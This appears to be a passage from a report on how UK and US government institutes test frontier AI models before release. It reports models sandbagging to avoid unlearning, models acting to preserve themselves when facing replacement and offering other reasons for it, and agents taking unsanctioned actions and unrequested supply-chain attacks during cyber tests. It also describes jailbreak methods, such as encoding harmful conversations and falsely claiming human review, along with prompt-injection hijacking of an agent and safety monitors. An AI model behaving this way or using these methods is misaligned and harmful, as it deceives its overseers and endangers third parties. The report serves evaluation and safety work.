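Fine-tuning may recover hidden abilities more easily from constructed models than from real ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained their models in the skill they then hid, which may have made it easier to recover. The password was also a simple rule, whereas a real model's underperformance might depend on its situation in more complicated ways. When they locked very small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The amount was still small, but these models performed only a toy task with lists of numbers.

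A real sandbagging model might be easier to catch than Cedar in one respect. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so Cedar didn't have to work out when to fail. A model that decided for itself to underperform might need to reason about it in writing, where a tester could see it. But it might also recognise that it was being trained, perform well until training ended, and then underperform again on other tasks, so one demonstration might not change it as it changed Cedar.

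The samples are also small. Taylor and colleagues' two games involved ten constructed models and one blue team, which they say is too few to estimate how often a method would work. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and all of Che's came from another. These experiments therefore can't provide the miss rate a developer would need to calculate how reassuring a clean result should be.

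The tests of gpt-oss are more realistic, because OpenAI was preparing the model for release and had not built it to hide anything. Removing refusals made a large difference on the biology test where the model had been refusing, but further training in cybersecurity made little difference. However, gpt-oss is only one model from 2025, and OpenAI had already trained it heavily. A newer model with a larger token budget might gain more from the same training.

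The results from constructed models are most useful as a warning about testing with prompts alone. Cedar shows that a skilled team with 160 hours to search can fail to find a model's hidden ability, and the unlearning experiments show that prompts can miss knowledge nobody intended the model to keep. A few artificial examples are enough to establish that such failures are possible, but showing that fine-tuning reliably prevents them would take many more, from ordinary models as well as constructed ones.

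## How the UK institute tests a model before release

UK AISI tests a new model in the weeks before its launch, on terms the developer has accepted, and cannot delay the release. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had started this work on models from leading companies by February 2024. It has since published a fairly detailed account of how it prepares and runs a test and what it needs from developers to do it well.

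### What the institute decides

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "a secondary check" and said it was not a regulator. It gives developers feedback without guaranteeing that the feedback is accurate, leaves the release decision to them, and doesn't aim to declare any system "safe".

Later in 2024 AISI explained this restraint by saying it thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify with confidence that a particular system is safe. It still saw several uses for outside tests. Testers with no stake in the product can check a company's claims, and they may find weaknesses that the developer can fix before launch. The government learns what is coming, and a state body can also use secret information about threats when it designs its tests.

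The AI Security Institute has not asked for more authority since. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The AI Security Institute gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute their recent core models before deployment. The institute says that the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include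 commitments to work with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless describe the arrangement as one of goodwill, and they no longer consider that goodwill certain after a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026.

With about 100 staff, the institute cannot test every model. In 2024 it chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computation went into training them and how widely the developer would make them available. It concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. For example, a small model built for one dangerous field might not need much computation.

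### Before the model arrives

Testers often get a model shortly before its launch, so AISI does as much work as it can beforehand. Staff design and document the experiments, have them reviewed, and draft the reports of the results. The institute approves all this before anyone starts setting up the model. AISI compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a study's methods before collecting the data.

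The preregistered plan covers the risk the test addresses, the tasks, the scoring and the analysis. It also sets out the form of the final report, including the kind of headline claims readers should expect. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while changes are still possible. The plan includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tools and settings, because testers can't choose those until they have tried the model.

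Preregistration makes it harder for testers to pick the most striking analysis after seeing the results. It protects less against reporting the best of several versions, because testers can still adjust the prompts and tools.

Each test should correspond to a specific path from a model's ability to real harm. If the worry is that the model will help an inexperienced person, the prompts should be ones a novice would write, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with real novices. In 2024, the institute hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. By December 2025, when the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it was also assessing models against developers' own risk thresholds.

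The institute also compares a model's scores with those of people or other AI models on the same tasks, and periodically runs its tests on public models. Its biology and chemistry tests each contain more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scores 50% on either test has done better than the experts.

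AISI gives each main AI company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, which staff use in technical work and messages about the test. Only people on a named list can see a given part of the work, and only if they need to. These measures address developers' fear of leaks from the institute. The institute also has to protect its own results, because testing a model can produce material more dangerous than the model itself, such as a working method for removing its safeguards.

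### From automated tests to human studies

AISI's testing plan has three tiers. Testers begin with quick automated tests and move to slower, more thorough work if the results are concerning or surprising.

| Tier | What testers do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Run automated tests in many areas | At the start | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
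| 2. Standard | Tailor prompts and tools to the model, develop new attacks, study individual successes and failures, and do some expert red teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant improvement on earlier leading models | 1–2 weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Do full expert red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies | After a significant jump in capability or worrying results in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

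The institute called this a pilot approach and described the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, so the times are plans, not records of actual exercises. Testing a model in all three tiers, one after another, could easily take more than a month.

To measure a model's cyber abilities, testers might first run a full set of capture-the-flag exercises automatically. If the model did better than its predecessors, staff would read its failed attempts, improve its tools and prompts, and run the exercises again. Experts would then explore what else it could do.

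In biology, the institute has also studied how much models help people. In one study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols in virology, some with the help of leading models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have. Automated tests can't measure such a difference, and the institute cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

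The tiers save effort, but they make the final result depend heavily on the weakest tests. For illustration, let Tier 1 miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time, and let the later tiers miss it 10% of the time when they get the chance to look:

overall chance of a miss = 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.1) = 37%

Even perfect later tiers would not change the 30%, because the testers would never reach those tiers. AISI recognises the problem and treats it as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next. Safety tuning makes the problem worse, since refusals lower the Tier 1 score and could make further testing look unnecessary. A high refusal rate should therefore be a reason to move to Tier 2, just as a high score is.

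Testers develop their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and score the model on another (a dev/test split). In one case, the institute spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including its system prompt and tools, and raised the model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

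The institute reports the 10-point gain for the development tasks in one place but elsewhere says those tasks were separate from the ones it scored. If the gain was measured on the development tasks, some of it may not carry over to new tasks. The work also took two weeks for one model in one field, which is as long as all of Tier 2 is supposed to take.

### Scores and the report to the developer

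Another AI model grades many of the open-ended answers, using marking schemes written by experts. AISI checks this grader against human scores. AISI can also award part marks or split a hard task into stages. If only the final flag counts, a model that completes four stages of a five-stage attack scores zero, but the government would want to know how close it came.

For its December 2025 report, the institute usually ran each task ten times per model. It calculated the uncertainty in a model's average score from the spread of its success rates across tasks:

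standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The standard error measures the chance variation from using these particular tasks. It doesn't account for refusals by the model or poor tools supplied by the testers, either of which could lower every score at once, so a small standard error doesn't show that the institute has found the most a model can do.

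The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before launch, so that the company can still act on them. In 2024 it was working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), its findings inform its work with companies, national security partners and other governments, and help companies make deployment decisions.

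The institute publishes only some of its findings and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models or companies behind its figures, but it says that developers gave the institute API access to checkpoints, in some cases before release or with safeguards different from those in the public version. A reader can't match a particular score with the access that produced it, which makes a low score hard to interpret.

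### Changes since 2024

By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 leading systems. It had also extended its tests of whether models might escape human control, and started testing how models behave when they could work against their users. For the sabotage tests described earlier, Souly and colleagues built a simulation of a model working inside an AI company. None of the models they tested could reliably tell records of the simulation from records of real use, although some suspected they were being tested.

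Since the 2024 post, the institute has also changed how it runs and interprets its tests. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 and has since released software for examining what agents did during a test. Another of its tools spends more computation where a result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The advice to read cyber results alongside their computing budget, which MLex reported in July 2026, is also new.

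The institute also tightened its security after agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and a review of how it designs tests. It also promised to check that models can solve each task by the intended route, because some of the faulty tasks had appeared impossible to solve within their limits.

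The institute had allowed internet access so that models would have the same tools as a human attacker. If these precautions limit what a model can use, it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. The institute hopes more precise controls will keep the tests realistic.

### What it asked developers for

In its 2024 post, AISI said that for high-quality tests it needed both a helpful-only model and the version the developer planned to release. It would use the helpful-only model to measure the danger and the release version to judge whether the developer's protections against that danger were sufficient.

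It also asked to be able to turn safeguards on and off. Developers have at least partly met this request. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* states that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' cyber filters to find out what the underlying model can do. This does not mean the institute always receives a helpful-only model.

The third request was for access to a fine-tuning API. AISI asked for this because users might improve a model in ways its developer had not foreseen, and because it wanted to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible. It also listed the launch of a fine-tuning API as a reason to test a model again.

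More than a year later, the AI Security Institute wrote that it often had no access to fine-tuning APIs. It gave this as one reason it might be underestimating what models can do, especially for determined attackers. The other reasons were that it did not use as much computation as possible and did not always build special software for each model. The institute largely controls those two factors, but only the developer can provide fine-tuning for a closed model.

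AISI did not ask for access to models' activations in 2024, although its later work gives a reason to want it. The institute prompted models to underperform deliberately, then tried to detect this sandbagging. In small models, probes that used the activations worked well on both easy and hard tasks, whereas monitors that used only the output and written reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, so the case for probes is not yet strong. By December 2025, the institute had not caught any model sandbagging in its ordinary tests.

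The institute also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's evaluators before and during the test. The evaluators know which methods bring out the model's abilities, what safeguards the company plans to use, and how the model did in internal tests. The institute can compare its own scores with those internal results. If its scores are much lower on similar tasks, it has probably set something up badly and can look for the fault before it reports.

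*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, by the AI Security Institute, says that by September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. However, a New York Times article that The Star published in 2026 as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how developers train their leading models. Without this information, the researchers may have trouble judging whether a model lacks an ability because its training data didn't cover it or because later training suppressed it.

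AISI was also concerned about having enough time to run the tests, check the results and report before launch. It considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy" model, one available earlier and similar enough to the version the developer will release. It left open how to define "similar enough". ARC faced this problem with GPT-4, whose released version differed from the ones it had tested.

Finally, AISI wanted to protect its tests, for example through guarantees that the developer would not log its queries. A log would give the developer a copy of much of the test. If those questions and their answers later entered the training data, even by accident, the next model could score well without having the skill being tested. The developer could also train a model to refuse those particular questions while it still answered similar ones. But a company that knows nothing about a test has little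 reason to trust the result and can't easily fix the problems the institute finds. AISI said it and the companies still had to work out how much to share.

### Testing the safeguards

Besides measuring capabilities, the institute tests how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. It does this to inform governments and to help developers improve their defences. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

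By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It compared two leading systems that their developers had released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse:

| System | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | 10 minutes | A weakness that was already public |
| Later release | More than 7 hours | A new jailbreak |

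Getting past the later system's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past the earlier one's. This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get past, and simple, widely known methods still worked on some recent systems. The six hours that the institute's experts needed for GPT-5.5 in 2026 can't be added to this comparison because they concerned cyber requests.

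The seven hours were also expert work, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Even so, seven hours is not much for a skilled attacker with a serious purpose. Once someone has published a method, others can use it in minutes, as the earlier system shows.

The jailbreaks also matter for capability tests, because the institute reports that they produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A skilled team with only a safety-tuned model may therefore learn much of what it would learn from a helpful-only version, if it finds a jailbreak in time.

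More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it. Safeguards that hold in the ordinary product may still fail for customers who can fine-tune the model or use an interface with fewer protections.

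The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, and eventually someone will release one with weak protection. Good safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse and give others time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The time needed to break a safeguard is therefore a more useful result than a pass or fail, although hours in the laboratory can't be converted directly into months of delay.

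By July 2026 AISI was also testing the monitors that AI companies use to watch models inside their own organisations. These monitors are meant to catch a model acting against its developer's wishes, which can happen before the public has access to it.

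## The access government institutes have had since 2024

Since late 2024 the British and American institutes have published results for several named models, and some developers have described what they gave the institutes. These accounts usually contain much more detail about the scores than about which version the testers had, how long they had it and what the developer let them do with it.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

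The two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, tested two models together in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, staff had "a limited period" of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST didn't say how many days this was.

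Each institute used its own tests. The US institute found that the new Claude solved 13 of 40 public cyber challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best of three comparison models. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. The new model solved 36% of the challenges at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, compared with 29% for the best comparison model.

In biology, the US institute asked the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and it mostly scored well below human experts. But when the institute gave the model software for such work, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

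Both institutes also attacked the model's safeguards. Public jailbreaks worked in most of the US tests, and the UK institute, which also used its own, routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes therefore had a safety-tuned model for at least this part of the work. NIST doesn't mention a helpful-only version or fine-tuning. It also doesn't say whether the people measuring capabilities used a jailbreak when the model refused a task, which would have made up for some of the missing access.

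In their technical report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they tuned their software to work well with Claude, partly to avoid underestimating the new model relative to the others. However, they spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost, and they warned that a larger budget might produce higher scores. They also expected users, who would have much more time, to find better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards.

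The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. Having fewer safeguards helps a capability test, but this early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran all the tests again. They still thought a version better suited to tools might do better on many of them.

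These faults make o1's weaker results hard to interpret. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 50% of the UK institute's software engineering tasks, while the best comparison model solved 67%. Either o1 was worse at software engineering or the early version still had trouble using its tools. ARC had the same difficulty interpreting GPT-4's results.

The US institute's cyber result is clearer. The institute gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 challenges (45%), compared with 14 for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. With only one attempt at each challenge, o1 would have solved about 35% on average.

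The UK institute's cyber result is less clear, because the two official accounts give different scores. The technical report lists 46% for o1 on apprentice-level tasks, equal to the best comparison model, while NIST's overview lists 36%. Neither account's description of the o1 tests mentions a helpful-only model or fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged the tests in its o1 system card but left out the results.

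### Deeper access in 2025

The following year, Google said that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing it, too late for the results to affect the launch. The outside groups that tested the model for Google had no fine-tuning access, though UK AISI may have had different terms.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute helpful-only versions "with certain guardrails removed", prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse. It also turned off some protections so that the institute could test others separately.

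The institute could even read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. A tester who can see why a monitor blocked a message can work out which part to change much sooner than an ordinary attacker, who learns only that the message was blocked.

The two teams met about once a week. The institute would find a way past a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without any monitor checking it. Testers would probably have missed these faults if they had tested only the model.

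OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour. Towards the end of the work, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that defeated all the safeguards, and it set off many warnings in the process. On the live product, those warnings would probably have led to a ban. The institute's success therefore shows that an attack existed, but a member of the public would have found it harder to develop one.

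That summer the American institute, CAISI, tested the security of a product, ChatGPT Agent, rather than a model's dangerous capabilities. It used early access to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique that hijacks an AI agent through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

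Anthropic published a similar account on the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company had given both institutes several versions of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The model versions ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to each added layer of defence.

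Anthropic also supplied helpful-only versions, which it said let testers measure what the model could do and score harmful output more precisely. For example, if a jailbreak gets an answer to a question about a pathogen, the tester can ask the helpful-only version the same question and compare the answers. If the jailbroken answer is much worse, the jailbreak has damaged the model's performance as well as removing its refusal.

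The testers could also see the filters' scores. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5, and rewording a message lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. The filter blocks both versions, so only a tester who sees the scores can tell that the rewording brought her closer to getting past it.

Testers used this access to find several universal jailbreaks. One encoded harmful conversations in a way the filters didn't detect, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that method. Testers could also get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material.

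Both posts come from companies with an interest in appearing open, but the institutes support the main points. The AI Security Institute wrote that both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed for this work. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's research had led to security improvements at both companies. None of these sources mentions the institutes fine-tuning a model.

### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

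Deep access over several months didn't guarantee much time with each new release. UK AISI received a version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 22 September 2025, according to its statement in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Engadget's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet* confirms that the model was released before the end of the month, so the institute had about a week at most to test it and write up its findings. Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked for the findings "on fairly short notice".

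In that time the institute made what it called a preliminary exploration of how the model behaves when it discovers or is told that its developer will replace it. In these scenarios the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. When it did, it tended to give other reasons, such as security concerns.

In 16.6% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 commented unprompted that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. This makes the improvement in its behaviour less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. But when the institute directly asked models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models, so it may simply have been more likely to comment on such signs.

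In its statement, the institute doesn't mention safeguards, a helpful-only version or fine-tuning. A safety-tuned version is the right one to test for questions about how the released model will behave, and Anthropic found no significant differences between this version and the final one on the behaviour the institute studied. Having only a week would have limited a dangerous-capability evaluation much more seriously. Apollo Research, which tested the model at the same time, found evidence that the model deliberately underperformed when given hints that a high score would lead to unlearning. Following up such a finding would take more than a few days.

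### Cyber tests in 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute specified that it had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported.

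OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that gains in cyber ability were therefore not limited to one family of models. These accounts don't show whether the institute had helpful-only versions of either model for its capability tests. The institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found the universal jailbreak described earlier.

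CAISI made a more general statement in May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supplied versions with reduced safeguards for testing. The statement is good evidence that US government testers don't have to rely on the public version, but the versions they received may not have been helpful-only.

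In July, UK AISI also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge, agents acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took most of these actions. The institute's decision to allow internet access contributed to the incident, and the models' configurations may have too.

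The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The result shows what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

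### Zero Energy

UK AISI's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network that two OpenAI models broke into in December 2026. Unlike earlier simulations, it has no route planted for the attacker to find. Its designers built it to resist attack, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence body. AISI confirms in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

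Each model started on a machine with common hacking tools and no login details for the network. It had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password in its scrambled form. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the institute gave the models only this objective. The models formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

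GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

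The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. The highest token limit in the institute's July study of computation was 50 million. If the institute counted tokens the same way in both cases, that limit would have ended at least half of these runs before the model finished, and the institute might have reported a much lower success rate.

The institute treated its results as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes its view that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". Better software, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results. The institute also gave the models no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up as a human attacker would. It had earlier wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the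 test.

However, "floor" describes what the models can do in a simulation like this one, and some features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a real network. Nobody was watching for intruders. One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. An error in the network setup also let the models reach internal systems that the institute had meant them to have to break into. The institute plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

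The institute disabled "cyber safeguards", which could mean filters alone or trained refusals as well. The ambiguity hardly matters for the two Astra models, since refusals clearly didn't stop them. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the headline results don't show how much of its failure came from lack of skill, refusals or poor use of its tools.

### The loss of access in autumn 2026

Until September 2026, the public argument over access was mostly about which version of a model testers got. Then it became uncertain whether the British institute would get some American models at all. Some details of what happened are on the record, but others come from unnamed officials.

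Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test it beforehand, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that British officials saw this as part of "a wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic didn't answer ITPro's questions about its reasons.

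The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main point to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The company had therefore not singled out the British institute. In June the US government had briefly restricted exports of two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That may have made the company more cautious about foreign access, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has given this as the reason.

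ITPro was probably wrong to call this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without letting the institute test it first.

The wider loss of access is less certain. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the practice by saying "they're American companies" and claimed that it applied to every new frontier model.

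Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* appeared. The institute's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the request, and described close work with the US government and both companies. The official's claim of a standing policy is also hard to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. That test would be consistent with the policy if American testers had gone first, but not with a general ban on British testing before release.

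On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models". According to The Indian Express, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. Narayan said he was confident that, after the government's conversations, the institute would be able to test the latest models. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

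The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger evidence that OpenAI was sharing again, because the company itself described the version the institute tested as pre-release. There is no equivalent evidence for Anthropic. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes a study of why Mythos 5 misbehaved in July, but no test of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The institute doesn't publish all its work, so it may have tested them privately.

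Testers can't easily make up the time lost to even a short interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put this one at 17 days, longer than the institute's plan allows for its entire second tier of testing. If US testers always go first and the launch date doesn't move, the British institute will have to test in whatever time is left.

### Which kinds of access have become usual

The table sets out the named cases. "Not stated" means that the official and press accounts described above don't settle the point.

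| Model and date | Version and safeguards | Helpful-only | Fine-tuning | Time | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Pre-release, safeguards on for jailbreak tests | Not stated | Not stated | "Limited period" | 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks; safeguards routinely beaten |
| o1, December 2024 | Early version without all safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | "Limited period" | Close to earlier models, but better at cryptography |
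| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Shared after release | Not stated | Not stated | None before release | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Several, from no safeguards to all | Yes | Not stated | Ongoing | Several universal jailbreaks |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | Prototypes, some safeguards off | Yes | Not stated | About three months | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
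| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Pre-release, safeguards not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About a week at most | Less self-preservation, more remarks about tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | First to complete a 32-step attack |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Safeguards on for jailbreak tests | Not stated | Not stated | Six hours to find a jailbreak, total not stated | Second to complete a simulated attack |
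| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Configurations not on sale | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra, before September 2026 release | Pre-release, cyber filters off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Pre-release, cyber safeguards off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs |

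OpenAI and Anthropic now usually give government testers less protected versions of their models than the public gets. Both companies have confirmed that these included helpful-only models in 2025. The evidence for 2026 is a little weaker, because the institutes' descriptions would also fit a safety-tuned model with its filters off. There is less evidence about Google. CAISI's statement about reduced safeguards was general, and the published accounts don't show that Google has given UK AISI a helpful-only Gemini.

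These cases are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, and most of CAISI's evaluations are unpublished. Companies are more likely to describe the access they gave when it was generous, and the institutes may be more likely to publish striking results.

Public evidence suggests that fine-tuning access has not become usual. The best evidence is UK AISI's statement in December 2025 that it often had no access to fine-tuning APIs. "Often" implies that it sometimes did, but none of the accounts in the table identifies such a case. When OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their work with the institutes, they listed safeguard prototypes, policy documents, classifier scores and monitors' reasoning as examples of deep access. If they had let the institutes fine-tune their models, they would probably have mentioned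 it.

The institute studied fine-tuning in its October 2026 work on protein models, which needed no developer's permission because the models' weights were public. It may soon have stronger reasons to study fine-tuning for cyberattacks, because the NCSC expects models with public weights to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and anyone will then be able to fine-tune them. Fine-tuning tests on today's closed models could give some warning of what that training would add, but they require the developers' permission.

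The lack of fine-tuning access matters little for Astra's success on Zero Energy, because the models had already shown the ability. It matters more for low scores, such as those of o1 in 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Sol failed with its cyber safeguards off, but the published accounts do not show whether it would still have failed after training on similar attacks.

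## Why developers withhold fine-tuning, and the alternatives

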